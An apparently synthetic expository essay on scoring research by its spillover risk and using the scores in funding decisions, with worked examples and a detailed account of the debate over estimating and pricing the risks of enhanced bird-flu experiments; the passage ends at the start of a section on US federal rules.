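# Scoring research by its spillover risk and using the scores in funding decisions

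## What spillover risk is and how a score can enter a funding decision

Spillover risk is the expected harm from uses of a piece of research other than the one its funder paid for. The expected harm is the sum of the sizes of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. A spillover score is any rating, category or number that gives someone's estimate of this risk for a single project or a whole field. Some research funders and oversight bodies, mostly in biology and artificial intelligence, produce such scores, or something close to them, before they release money.

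In a much-cited example from pest control, Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for mice made a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They did this work around the turn of the century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and noted how quickly the work had appeared in the open literature. The published paper was enough to carry this risk outside the laboratory, even if the virus never escaped.

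Biologists usually call such work dual-use research, meaning that its results can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) defines dual-use risk as potential harm from the misapplication of beneficial research. Spillover risk is slightly broader because it also includes harm from research that isn't misused. For example, work meant to make an AI system safer can also make it more capable in general, which is known as a capabilities externality.

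Accident risk, the expected harm from the research work itself going wrong, is a separate quantity. Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, give the example of Pirbright in England, where poorly maintained drains caused an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2007. Governments paid for the slaughter of animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid more for food. Mending a drain lowers accident risk but doesn't stop anyone from misusing a published method. An assessor can use laboratory records and models of disease spread to estimate the probability of each step in an escape, whereas an estimate of misuse depends on the intentions and skills of people nobody has identified. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank misuse as harder to estimate than accidents, though still easier than the benefits of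 research.

Economists tend to use "spillover" for a benefit. A knowledge spillover is the benefit people get from research they did not pay for, and it is a standard argument for public funding of science. Knowledge spillovers and spillover risk are both externalities, which are effects of a decision that fall on third parties rather than on the decision-maker. *Patent Law's Externality Asymmetry* gives vaccination as a positive example, because it also protects the neighbours, and a polluting factory as a negative one. According to Farquhar and colleagues, grant reviewers already count some positive externalities as part of scientific merit, but have far weaker tools and intuitions for negative ones.

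Research security also differs from spillover risk. Governments and universities use the term for protection against the theft of results and covert foreign influence on researchers, so the concern is who obtains the work. The owner of a stolen battery design may lose a market without anyone being endangered, and a method published in an open journal may be dangerous even though no one stole it.

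One reason to judge spillover risk at the funding stage is that later checks are weak. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals in which none reported having refused a submission on biosecurity grounds. Ordinary grant review is also not enough by itself. Cotton-Barratt, in notes on a policy proposal, finds a convincing case for avoiding very risky research wherever a safer approach would yield the same benefits, but adds that no natural mechanism enforces that choice.

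### Differential technological development

Most thinking about spillover scores draws on an idea that Bostrom set out in the same 2002 paper. He argued that if a technology is feasible and commercially attractive, probably nobody can stop its development altogether, and some people will evade a ban. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal if the technology is a weapon that copies itself in the wild. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom used the term differential technological development for a policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delaying biological weapons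 for as long as possible. He treated work that helps attack and defence equally as neutral for security, with an exception for work done by countries "we identify as responsible".

Twenty years later, a group based mostly at Oxford turned this into advice for funders and regulators. Their preprint, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022, revised December 2023), proposes looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and asking which of them reduce the risks of others. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes three kinds of risk-reducing technology. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, defensive technologies lower the risk without changing the risky technology, and substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk.

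Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples in a later chapter. In *Differential Technology Development*, he counts the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s as a safety technology. Seat belts and airbags are defensive technologies, and clean energy is a substitute for fossil fuel. The categories matter to a funder because each kind of technology fails in a different way. A safety technology is useless unless the people in charge of the risky technology adopt it, and Sandberg recounts that the military resented the locks, was slow to install them and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A defensive technology doesn't need their cooperation, but it has to reach everyone who is exposed to the risk.

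Sandbrink and colleagues say the approach is practical only if someone can anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and someone can change its timing relative to other technologies. They make the modest claim that both are "sometimes viable", and their wording has become more modest over time. The first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), proposed a "principle". The 2023 revision used "consideration" in its title and presented the approach as one lens among several, not a substitute for broader governance. The peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), replaced Bostrom's term with a new one.

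There is better evidence that technologies can be sped up than that they can be slowed down. Sandberg cites solar power, where persistent support helped cut module prices by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative shipments. He also mentions the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but he calls them bad examples because they were funded because of an arms race. He finds that bans can work if the technology needs large, visible infrastructure, if few people want it, or if a single body decides, although none of the bans he reviewed was completely effective.

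Some formal models find value in delay. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a technology that can pass from a bad state to a good one. The rate at which this happens falls, or at least never rises, as the technology's scale grows, because harms at large scale are harder to mitigate. Keeping the scale small therefore gives society time to learn about the risk and develop a remedy. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) sets out a case for faster growth. If every year carries some chance of catastrophe, a society that sooner becomes rich enough to spend heavily on safety may face less danger in total. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because defensive technologies would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. This is a reason not to rely on defence alone,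 but it does not settle whether the next grant should go to a vaccine or to work on making a virus more transmissible.

### The objection that research is too unpredictable

The most obvious criticism is of the first condition. Researchers don't know in advance what they will find, so it is hard to see how anybody could score the consequences. *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use* accepts that life-science research lies along a spectrum of risk but doubts that anyone can place a given project on it. Nuclear weapons needed metallurgy, but the early metallurgists can hardly have suspected this. Sandberg's example is a stronger objection, because it involves professional assessors who had every reason to look for military uses and missed one. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how to shape surfaces so that they would not reflect radar. Military censors saw no value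 in the work and let him publish, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

The complaint also has a structural version. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates a dilemma from the historian of science David Collingridge: while a technology is young enough to control, its harms are too poorly known to justify controlling it.

Critics could also cite a business survey, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation*, of 300 large corporations about their most successful recent project. The companies had first expected 92 percent of these projects to be merely incremental, but 93 percent turned out to be substantial or radical innovations. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a survey of successes alone cannot show whether the early ratings separated good projects from bad ones. The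 survey also covered the size of the innovations and not their potential for harm.

Sandberg replies that such judgements can be unreliable and are sometimes impossible, but not always. For example, it is fairly obvious that solar power is good on balance and that a new long-lived environmental toxin is bad. He expects useful foresight in three circumstances. The first is when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, as when an experiment sets out to make a dangerous pathogen more transmissible. The second is when the technology improves in small steps, so that experience with today's version carries over to the next. The third is when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch what it does. Slow spread also weakens Collingridge's dilemma somewhat, because a protective technology can still help after the harm has become visible, as happened with car safety.

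This answers the objection for only part of research, and the objection still holds for the rest. No useful score existed for early metallurgy, and a funder should probably ignore the score for work of that kind. When the dangerous property is the stated aim of an experiment, researchers can't claim, as the metallurgists could, that the danger was unforeseeable. The harder cases in between are technologies whose effects people can foresee but not agree on. In a 2002 paper, for example, Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could go extinct, but later recommends superintelligence as especially worth promoting because it would help against other dangers.

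The objection that harms are too unpredictable to score also applies to benefits, which grant reviewers already forecast. Farquhar and colleagues argue that benefits are the more uncertain of the two, because an assessor cannot even list the possible scenarios. A funder who refuses to score harm because it is uncertain ought to have the same qualms about scoring merit. However, the argument is strongest for accidents. The large US-commissioned assessment of pathogen experiments that Farquhar and colleagues rely on quantified the risk of accidents and some security risks, but left out the risk from the information that the research would reveal, which is the core of spillover risk.

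### Gate, deduction, charge and reserved share

A score changes nothing until a funder attaches a rule to it. There are four main ways of doing so.

A gate bars funding, or sends the proposal to further review, when the score passes a threshold. It needs only a rough category of risk and is easy to explain to applicants. Farquhar and colleagues object to fixed rules about which techniques are too risky. They argue that more important research justifies more risk, and that a rule based only on harm cannot allow for this.

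A deduction subtracts expected harm from expected benefit before the funder ranks the proposals. This is the textbook method and the most demanding, because both quantities have to be in the same unit. Sandbrink (2023) suggests a much milder method in *Panoptic dual-use management*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford that sketches tiered dual-use scores for virology. Funders would use the scores as a tiebreaker between projects near the funding cutoff. Most decisions would stay the same, but researchers would have a reason to propose the less risky of two designs.

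A charge makes the project or its funder pay an amount equal to the expected harm. Farquhar and colleagues favour this because reviewers can continue to judge merit against cost, using a more accurate cost, and because a laboratory that pays for its risk saves money by reducing it. They describe two ways to set the price. In one, the law makes laboratories liable and requires them to insure, so insurers calculate the premium. In the other, a central body commissions the estimate and collects the money. For spillover risk, a centrally set price is more plausible, because liability requires someone a court can hold responsible, and there may be no such person if a stranger misuses a published result years later.

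With a reserved share, the funder sets aside a fixed part of the budget for protective research. It needs to know only which projects count as protective, not how dangerous each project is. Sandberg thinks researchers will accept measures of this sort more readily, because they fight cuts to their field and welcome new money. He also argues that when many funders judge independently, a harmful project needs just one over-optimistic backer to go ahead (the "unilateralist's curse"), and that protective work benefits in the same way, since it too needs only one funder to see its worth.

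### Three projects and money for two

The rules can lead to different decisions even when everyone accepts the same figures. Suppose projects A, B and C cost the same and the budget covers two of them. Benefits and harms are in a common unit, and the last column shows the result if every harm is really three times the estimate.

| Project | Benefit | Expected harm | Benefit minus harm | Benefit divided by harm | Benefit minus tripled harm |
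|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2.5 | −2 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 15 | 2.4 |

Ranking by benefit minus harm selects A and B, with a combined net value of 11. Ranking by benefit divided by harm selects C and B, with a combined net value of 7.8, and so does barring any project whose expected harm is above 2. A funder who trusts the figures should subtract, because replacing A with C gives up 7 units of benefit to avoid 3.8 units of harm. Division can also favor trivial projects. A project with a benefit of 0.1 and a harm of 0.001 would score 100 and rank above all three.

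Subtraction requires a lot of trust in the harm estimates. With the harms tripled, A does more harm than good, and subtraction picks B and C. A smaller error is enough to change the decision. A falls behind B once the harms exceed the estimates by a third, and at about 1.84 times the estimates it also falls behind C and drops out of the budget. Farquhar and colleagues call even the better-founded estimates for laboratory accidents highly uncertain, so an error of that size would not be surprising. Tripling the harms does not change the ranking under division, because every ratio shrinks by the same factor. Division is therefore more useful than it first appears to an assessor who can tell which project is riskier but has no idea of the scale of the harms. The fixed gate reacts most strongly. B's harm rises to 3, so only C passes and half the budget goes unspent.

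Suppose each project costs 2 in the same unit, so the budget is 4. Adding the original harm estimates raises the full prices to 6 for A, 3 for B and 2.2 for C. The budget of 4 now covers either B or C, but no pair. Farquhar and colleagues foresee this problem and suggest that governments could raise research budgets to compensate. Which projects are funded then depends on the size of the increase. A budget of 9 covers A and B, the pair with the largest benefit and the same pair chosen under subtraction. A budget of 5.2 exactly covers B and C but is too small for A.

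Now suppose C is a protective project, such as a diagnostic test, and the funder reserves half the budget for protective work. C gets that half, and the other half goes to A, which leads B on benefit and on benefit minus harm. The total expected harm is 4.2, not much below the 5 for A and B, so a reserved share by itself does little to limit risky work. But adding up the projects' values separately assumes they are independent, and differential technological development is based on the idea that they often are not. If the test arrives before anyone can misuse A's results, and cuts A's harm by more than 55 percent, then A and C together are worth more than A and B. Scoring each proposal separately leaves out this effect.

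### If someone else would do the work anyway

Some of what a project leads to would often have happened without the grant, but so far the grant has received credit and blame for all of it. The counterfactual share is the part of a project's effects, good and bad, that would not have happened without the grant.

Suppose that 80 percent of A's effects would happen without the grant, because another laboratory is about to run the same experiment. The grant is then responsible for a fifth of the benefit (2) and a fifth of the harm (0.8), so its net value drops from 6 to 1.2. If B and C depend fully on their grants, A falls from first to last, and a funder who subtracts harm from benefit now picks B and C even with the original harm estimates.

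Applicants and their defenders usually answer worries about risk by saying that someone else will do the work anyway. This is a partial answer, because the grant then adds less harm than it seemed to, but it also weakens the case for funding by the same proportion. The argument cannot justify a project that is harmful on balance. If the harms are tripled, A's grant brings a benefit of 2 and a harm of 2.4, which is a smaller loss than before but still a loss. The argument helps the applicant more under a gate. If the funder counts only the harm that the grant itself adds, A's harm without the tripling is 0.8, well under the threshold of 2, so a project that the gate used to bar may now compete. A still loses to B and C on benefit, but only if the reviewers discount its benefit as well as its harm.

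The claim that someone else will do the research if one funder refuses is often at least partly true. Sandberg describes how, after the US Congress barred federal money in 1996 for research that creates or destroys human embryos, private funders carried on and several states funded the work themselves to keep researchers from moving abroad. The field survived, so even a very large funder's refusal removed only some of the work.

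Benefit and harm need not shrink by the same proportion, though. If 80 percent of A's benefit would arrive anyway but only half of its harm, perhaps because the rival laboratory would keep the dangerous details secret, the grant adds a benefit of 2 and a harm of 2, so its net value is zero. Timing can also affect benefit and harm differently. A grant that brings a result forward by three years adds three years of benefit, but it may also add three years in which the method is public and the vaccine is not ready.

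## Estimating and pricing the risk of enhanced-pathogen experiments

Setting either a deduction or a charge requires an estimate of expected harm. Between 2014 and 2017, several scientists and a US government contractor tried to estimate this harm for a small group of experiments that made bird flu spread more easily between mammals. These experiments are part of gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties.

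The dispute began with H5N1, a bird flu strain that had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. As *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* (2021) recounts, two laboratories made viruses that spread between ferrets. They wanted to find genetic signs that a strain could spread between mammals, so that health authorities could watch for them in nature. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a US government advisory body, then asked for a halt to publication while it considered whether the details could help someone build a weapon. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025), the researchers announced a 60-day pause in January 2012 but did not end it until a year later. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal money for such work on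 influenza and on two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, until it had a policy.

### The high estimate

Two public health researchers, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, supported the funding pause and sketched the calculation they wanted the government to carry out. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had already argued that even a moderate programme of this research would put many lives at risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiply four quantities:

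expected deaths = chance of a laboratory infection × chance that it spreads worldwide × people infected × share of them who die

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated the chance of infection from two sources. The first was US reports on "select agents", which are dangerous pathogens and toxins under special regulation. Between 2004 and 2010, laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four containment levels, reported four staff infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. The second was data from the laboratories of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about one per 100 years of full-time work by one person.

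The estimated chance of worldwide spread draws on a simulation in which 10 to 20 percent of infections with a transmissible flu virus escaped control, and on simpler models that gave 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying 0.2 percent by 5 to 60 percent gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance that a laboratory starts a pandemic in a given year.

Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population. Nobody can know in advance what share of those infected would die. Lipsitch and Inglesby use 60 percent, the rate among known human cases of H5N1, as the worst case, and 1 percent for a greatly weakened virus. In a world of about 7 billion people, these rates give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. Their paper gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the lower figure looks like a slip, because 1 percent of 24 percent of 7 billion is 17 million, and their final result follows only from that figure.

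The estimate is 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. With the NIAID data, it is between 10,000 and more than 10 million for each year of full-time work. An expected toll of 2,000 is an average over a very large number of years with no pandemic and a few catastrophic ones. The range is wide mostly because the death rate varies 60-fold and the chance of spread varies 12-fold.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative and said it could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because many of the laboratories take more precautions than biosafety level 3 requires, and because a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. It may be too low because it includes infections only from level 3 laboratories but laboratory-years from levels 2, 3 and 4. It also leaves out countries with weaker safety standards and losses other than deaths.

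### The low estimate

Ron Fouchier, who ran one of the ferret studies at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, replied in the same journal a few weeks later with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He accepts the form of the calculation but argues that average laboratories are a poor guide to his own.

He begins with the same US reports. None of the four infections involved a virus, so he puts the rate for viruses below one infection in 2,044 laboratory-years. About 10,000 people a year had access to the laboratories over the seven years, so the rate is also below one infection in 70,000 person-years. He divides this rate by ten to account for sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs. Vaccinating the staff removes another 65 percent of the risk, and prompt antiviral treatment after an exposure removes 80 percent of what is left.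 The result is less than one infection per 10 million person-years, or less than one in a million years for a facility with ten people.

Fouchier then reduces the 5 to 60 percent chance of spread. He divides it by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, and by another 100 because quarantine would leave an infected worker with at most one contact instead of about 100. He also divides it by 2 because the virus is adapted to ferrets. Multiplying all his estimates gives less than one infection with onward spread every 33 billion years. He calls the death tolls in the high estimate unrealistic, but doesn't estimate a death toll himself.

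### A gap of 40 million

The two estimates use different units, but applying Fouchier's rate to ten people for a year makes them comparable. His estimate of the chance of a pandemic is then about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The table breaks this difference into its parts.

| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Divides the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | Fewer than one instead of four |
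| Counts ten people, not an average laboratory | 3.4 | About 34 people had access per laboratory |
| Better containment and training | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 2.9 | Published effectiveness of 65 percent |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Published effectiveness of 80 percent |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, with supporting studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | Assumed fall in contacts |
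| Virus adapted to ferrets | 2 | Assumption |

Three round numbers (10, 100 and 100) multiply to 100,000, and everything else contributes a factor of about 400. The dispute is therefore mostly about how well safeguards work, and much less about the accident records both sides cite.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, object to nearly every step. On the first step, they point out that seeing no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 2,044. The usual statistical upper bound is three divided by the number of years, which gives 0.15 percent, hardly less than the 0.2 percent they started with. They also mention viral infections in or from high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom, none of which would appear in the US reports.

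They think Fouchier counts vaccines and drugs twice, since workers in many of the laboratories behind the 0.2 percent figure already had such protection. They call the factor of 10 for containment arbitrary, although they accept that better precautions deserve some credit. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff moved dangerous material out of a containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was harmless, and the sealed cabinets there couldn't protect people in the laboratory that received it. For reduced shedding, they estimate a factor of 5 to 8 instead of 100, and only if somebody notices the infection in time.

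This last condition is the weakest point in the low estimate. Multiplying the factors assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but drugs after exposure and quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, these two safeguards together can't reduce the risk more than tenfold, even if they always work in the other nine cases. Fouchier divides the risk by 500 to account for them because he expects electronic monitoring and visual inspection to catch almost every exposure. Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found no identifiable direct cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that many exposures go unnoticed.

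Granting much of Fouchier's argument still leaves an estimate far above his. Dividing the original high estimate by 10 for better containment and by 5 to 8 for reduced shedding lowers it by a factor of 50 to 80, to a range from roughly 25 to roughly 28,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. The true figure could be lower, but it would match Fouchier's only if safeguards almost never failed together, and his letter contains no data on how often they do.

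If Fouchier's argument about ferrets is right and the altered viruses are unlikely to spread among people, the experiments are less dangerous, but their results are also a worse guide to which wild strains threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby illustrate this with a case in which only a quarter of the altered strains would be dangerous to humans. The risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, a level they still consider very high, and health authorities who relied on the results would be misdirected three times out of four.

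Fouchier also argues that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Even on the high estimate, the yearly chance of a natural pandemic is roughly 30 to 300 times the chance of one from a single laboratory. But this comparison isn't enough to decide whether to fund an experiment, because a funder needs to know whether the experiment reduces the risk from natural pandemics by more than the laboratory risk it adds.

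Better records could narrow the gap considerably. The most useful records would show how often workers become infected per hour of hands-on work with viruses, and how many of those infections someone notices before they spread. Regular blood tests of staff could help measure both. But the properties of a virus that nobody has made yet will stay uncertain until after the experiment, too late to inform the funding decision.

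### The US government's risk assessment

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, commissioned a much larger calculation from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. NSABB (2016) describes it as an independent assessment of risks and benefits. Gryphon Scientific's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) has four parts, covering accidents, deliberate acts against a laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits. The work took eight months. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) complained that outsiders had less than a month to comment on a thousand-page draft. He commented only on the chapter on accidents.

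NIH had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but Gryphon estimated relative risk, the change in risk when a laboratory works with an altered virus instead of a natural one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, explain that they had no choice because data were lacking. Human error was the largest source of accident risk in their models, but they found only one set of error measurements from biological laboratories, so they borrowed rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, identifies that set as data on animal bites. The United States had no complete system for recording laboratory accidents and, according to Ritterson and Casagrande, seemed to have no count of its high-containment laboratories.

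A relative estimate avoids much of this problem. Gryphon calculated accident risk by multiplying the chance of an infection outside containment, the chance that the resulting outbreak escapes local control, and the harm of a global outbreak. If people in the same laboratory handle two viruses in the same way, the chance of infection is usually about the same for both, so it cancels out when one risk is divided by the other. In one of Casagrande's examples, an altered seasonal flu strain is two to three times as likely to escape control as its parent and could cause ten times as many deaths, so its risk is 20 to 30 times as high.

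However, a funder can't tell from this ratio whether the research is acceptable. Casagrande asked an expert meeting whether a tenfold or hundredfold increase from a low level would be enough to refuse funding, and whether it mattered if someone down the hall was working on a more dangerous natural virus. Nobody had agreed on a benchmark. The draft had used a historical pandemic strain for comparison, until the team realised that immunity in the population had made that strain less dangerous than another. Casagrande concluded that choosing any particular strain was arbitrary, and that regulators should instead set a maximum risk for each level of containment. They would need absolute risk estimates to enforce these limits.

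Gryphon assessed benefits qualitatively, judging whether a type of experiment offered something that other research could not. It found some types critical, for example for testing new drugs. Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted this comparison to cover the whole research portfolio, because money spent on altered viruses could pay for other flu research, vaccines or surveillance instead. The philosopher Michael Selgelid, who wrote a separate ethical analysis, reports in *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) that the critics wanted an experiment's extra risk weighed against the extra benefits it offers over safer alternatives.

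The assessment didn't end the dispute. The government later wrote rules for reviewing individual proposals, but Ritterson and Casagrande noted that its 2017 guidance did not adopt a recommendation for a database of accidents and near misses. They wanted $5 million a year for safety research and incident tracking, about a thousandth of NIAID's budget. In 2023 an editorial, *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern*, stated that the controversy had never been resolved and that the COVID-19 pandemic had revived it.

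### What the numbers leave out

Nearly all of these figures measure accident risk. Cabinets, vaccines and quarantine protect against an infected laboratory worker, but they don't stop someone from misusing the published paper. Lipsitch and Inglesby left deliberate misuse out of their calculation and asked for experts to assess it separately. Fouchier's factors don't cover it either, even though the NSABB had intervened because of fears of misuse.

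Gryphon made more progress on theft and sabotage. It had no reliable rate for such acts, so it calculated how often they would have to happen to match the risk from accidents. According to Casagrande, the threshold was one incident every 50 to 200 years in which someone secretly infects a member of the public. Similar thefts had happened often enough for him to recommend giving security as much attention as safety. This method is useful when the probability is unknown, because a decision-maker only has to judge whether it is above or below a threshold.

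Theft is a danger from the laboratory itself. Spillover risk in the narrower sense is the harm that published results make possible, and Gryphon assessed it only qualitatively. The team asked whether the information could help someone cause harm, whether the methods were already public, and who had the skill and motive to use them. If the methods were already published, it counted no remaining risk. On this basis, it found little information risk left in influenza research and more in coronavirus research.

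This is reasonable for judging the next grant, because a second paper with the same method adds little danger. The counterfactual share is based on the same reasoning. It also implies that if a funder waits for publication before scoring a field, most of the spillover risk will already exist. The first grant creates most of that risk, and the funder has to decide on it with the least evidence.

Another reason misuse is harder to estimate than accidents is that a published method stays available for good. An accident can happen only while the laboratory is working, so its risk can be stated per year of work. If publication creates a small chance *p* of catastrophic misuse each year, the chance over *T* years is roughly *p* times *T*, and an assessor knows neither. Lipsitch and Inglesby point out that the estimate must cover anyone who could use the method now or at any time in the future,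 when the necessary skills may be more common. Farquhar and colleagues reply that insurers already sell cover against terrorism, which also depends on the intentions of unknown people. Those insurers can compare their models with a record of past attacks, but there is no comparable record of pandemics caused by someone following a scientific paper.

### Charging for the expected harm

Farquhar and colleagues favour a charge that requires an estimate of the risk but not of the scientific benefits. Whoever sets the charge would convert the expected harm into money, using a standard value for each life.

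They don't work out an example, but the dispute provides the figures for one. If a pandemic killed 17 million people, the bottom of the high estimate's range, and each life were valued at $1 million purely for illustration, the pandemic would cost $17 trillion. The table uses Fouchier's highest probability and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest, so the two sides are as close together as their estimates allow. The last column shows the expected payout if the law limits liability to $10 billion.

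| Source of the probability | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Full charge per year | Premium with a $10 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouchier | 3 in 100 billion | about $500 | 30 cents |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby | 1 in 10,000 | $1.7 billion | $1 million |

A charge of $500 wouldn't affect any grant, while $1.7 billion is more than a third of NIAID's 2016 budget. The charge is therefore either negligible or effectively a ban, depending on whose estimate the funder believes, and only an amount between these extremes would work as a price. For a laboratory with a budget of around $1 million a year, the charge equals the budget when the yearly chance of a pandemic is about 1 in 17 million. Assessors could make a decision without agreeing on the exact risk, as long as they agreed on whether it is well above or well below that level. The two sides disagree even on this, since one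 estimate is far below that level and the other is far above it.

The central body would also struggle to set the charge. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could do something like the Gryphon analysis, but Gryphon could only estimate ratios, and a charge requires an absolute figure. With a ratio, the body could charge 20 times as much for one virus as for another, but it wouldn't know how much to charge for either.

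### Who would pay, and who would set the price

One advantage of insurance is that the insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk. Insurance also helps when a laboratory could never pay for the damage it might cause. Many universities self-insure, and a university that would go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone has little financial reason to worry about the worst outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues call such institutions "judgment-proof". They propose making laboratories legally liable even without negligence. After the foot-and-mouth outbreak at Pirbright, nobody could recover damages because no particular party could be shown to have been negligent.

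Farquhar and colleagues say that a global pandemic would bankrupt even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. They propose a limit on liability and compare it with the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law that made operators of private nuclear plants strictly liable and required them to buy the most insurance available. Under the current version, the operators together must also cover more than $10 billion in losses beyond their individual policies. They don't have to set this money aside in advance, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk. Farquhar and colleagues think that catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, might be safer.

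Capping liability greatly lowers the premium. If liability is capped at $10 billion and the loss is $17 trillion, the premium covers only one part in 1,700 of the expected harm. On the high estimate, the premium falls from an amount that would have stopped the research to $1 million a year, which a well-funded laboratory might pay. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a high enough cap would still encourage caution. That is plausible for ordinary accidents with limited damage, but the expected harm from these experiments comes almost entirely from a rare global outbreak, and the public would bear nearly all of that loss. Farquhar and colleagues accept that regulators would have to deal with the most extreme risks, so insurance can't replace a gate for these experiments.

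The market may also fail to find the right price. Farquhar and colleagues expect insurers to avoid underpricing, knowing that the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to win the business and then lose money on it. This works when claims arrive often enough to expose a mistake. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, an insurer with ten laboratories could charge far too little for a century and probably never find out. The market would also be small, and building a risk model might cost more than the business would earn. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that governments could subsidise the models, but private insurance would then depend on publicly funded risk assessment.

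A central body doesn't need a willing insurer and could also charge for the risk of misuse. But it would rely heavily on judgement and have no profit motive, so interested parties could influence its estimate more easily. Lipsitch and Inglesby insisted in 2014 that people without a personal stake should direct the assessment. This is difficult because the people who know the procedures best are often those who want to do the experiments. Gryphon, for example, had to interview researchers to learn how often they did certain work and in what quantities.

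Both kinds of charge could damage the records they depend on. A laboratory that expects to pay more after reporting an accident has a reason not to report it, and Ritterson and Casagrande found that institutions were already reluctant to share such information. Farquhar and colleagues suggest ignoring recent accidents when setting the charge, or forbidding insurers to raise premiums after a report. That protects reporting, but the price then doesn't reflect evidence that a laboratory is unsafe. It might be better to set prices by broad category of work, as Farquhar and colleagues propose to reduce administration, and to use accident reports to update the price for everyone in a category. An individual laboratory would then have little to lose by reporting, but it would also save less by becoming safer.

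Critics could also object that the scheme would charge researchers for the harm they may cause without paying them for the good. If an experiment helps other groups develop a vaccine, the laboratory that did it may earn nothing from the lives saved, but it would still pay for the lives put at risk. The charge could then stop research whose benefits outweigh its risks. This is less of a problem with a public funder, whose reviewers already give credit for wider benefits. A private company that has to buy insurance gets no such credit, and may drop a useful project because most of its value would go to other people.

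Finally, laboratories might move their work to a country that doesn't impose a charge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many researchers to prefer staying at leading institutions, and suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before accepting certain papers. However, journals can enforce this only after the experiment is finished, and only on laboratories that want to publish.

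## US federal funding rules for high-risk biology, 2012 to 2026

The US government is the largest funder of biology. Since 2012, its agencies have managed the risks of this research by sorting projects into or out of a category of concern. Projects in the category need extra review or get no money, but they aren't charged for their risk. None of the rules sets a numerical threshold. The score is a yes or a no, sometimes with a "possibly" in between, so funding decisions depend heavily on how officials word the category and who applies it.

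### A short list, a pause and a review that few projects reached

The categories go back to a 2004 National Research Council report, usually called the Fink Report, which recommended reviewing certain "experiments of concern". *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) traces the history from that report to a 2012 White House policy for funding agencies and a 2014 companion policy for research institutions.

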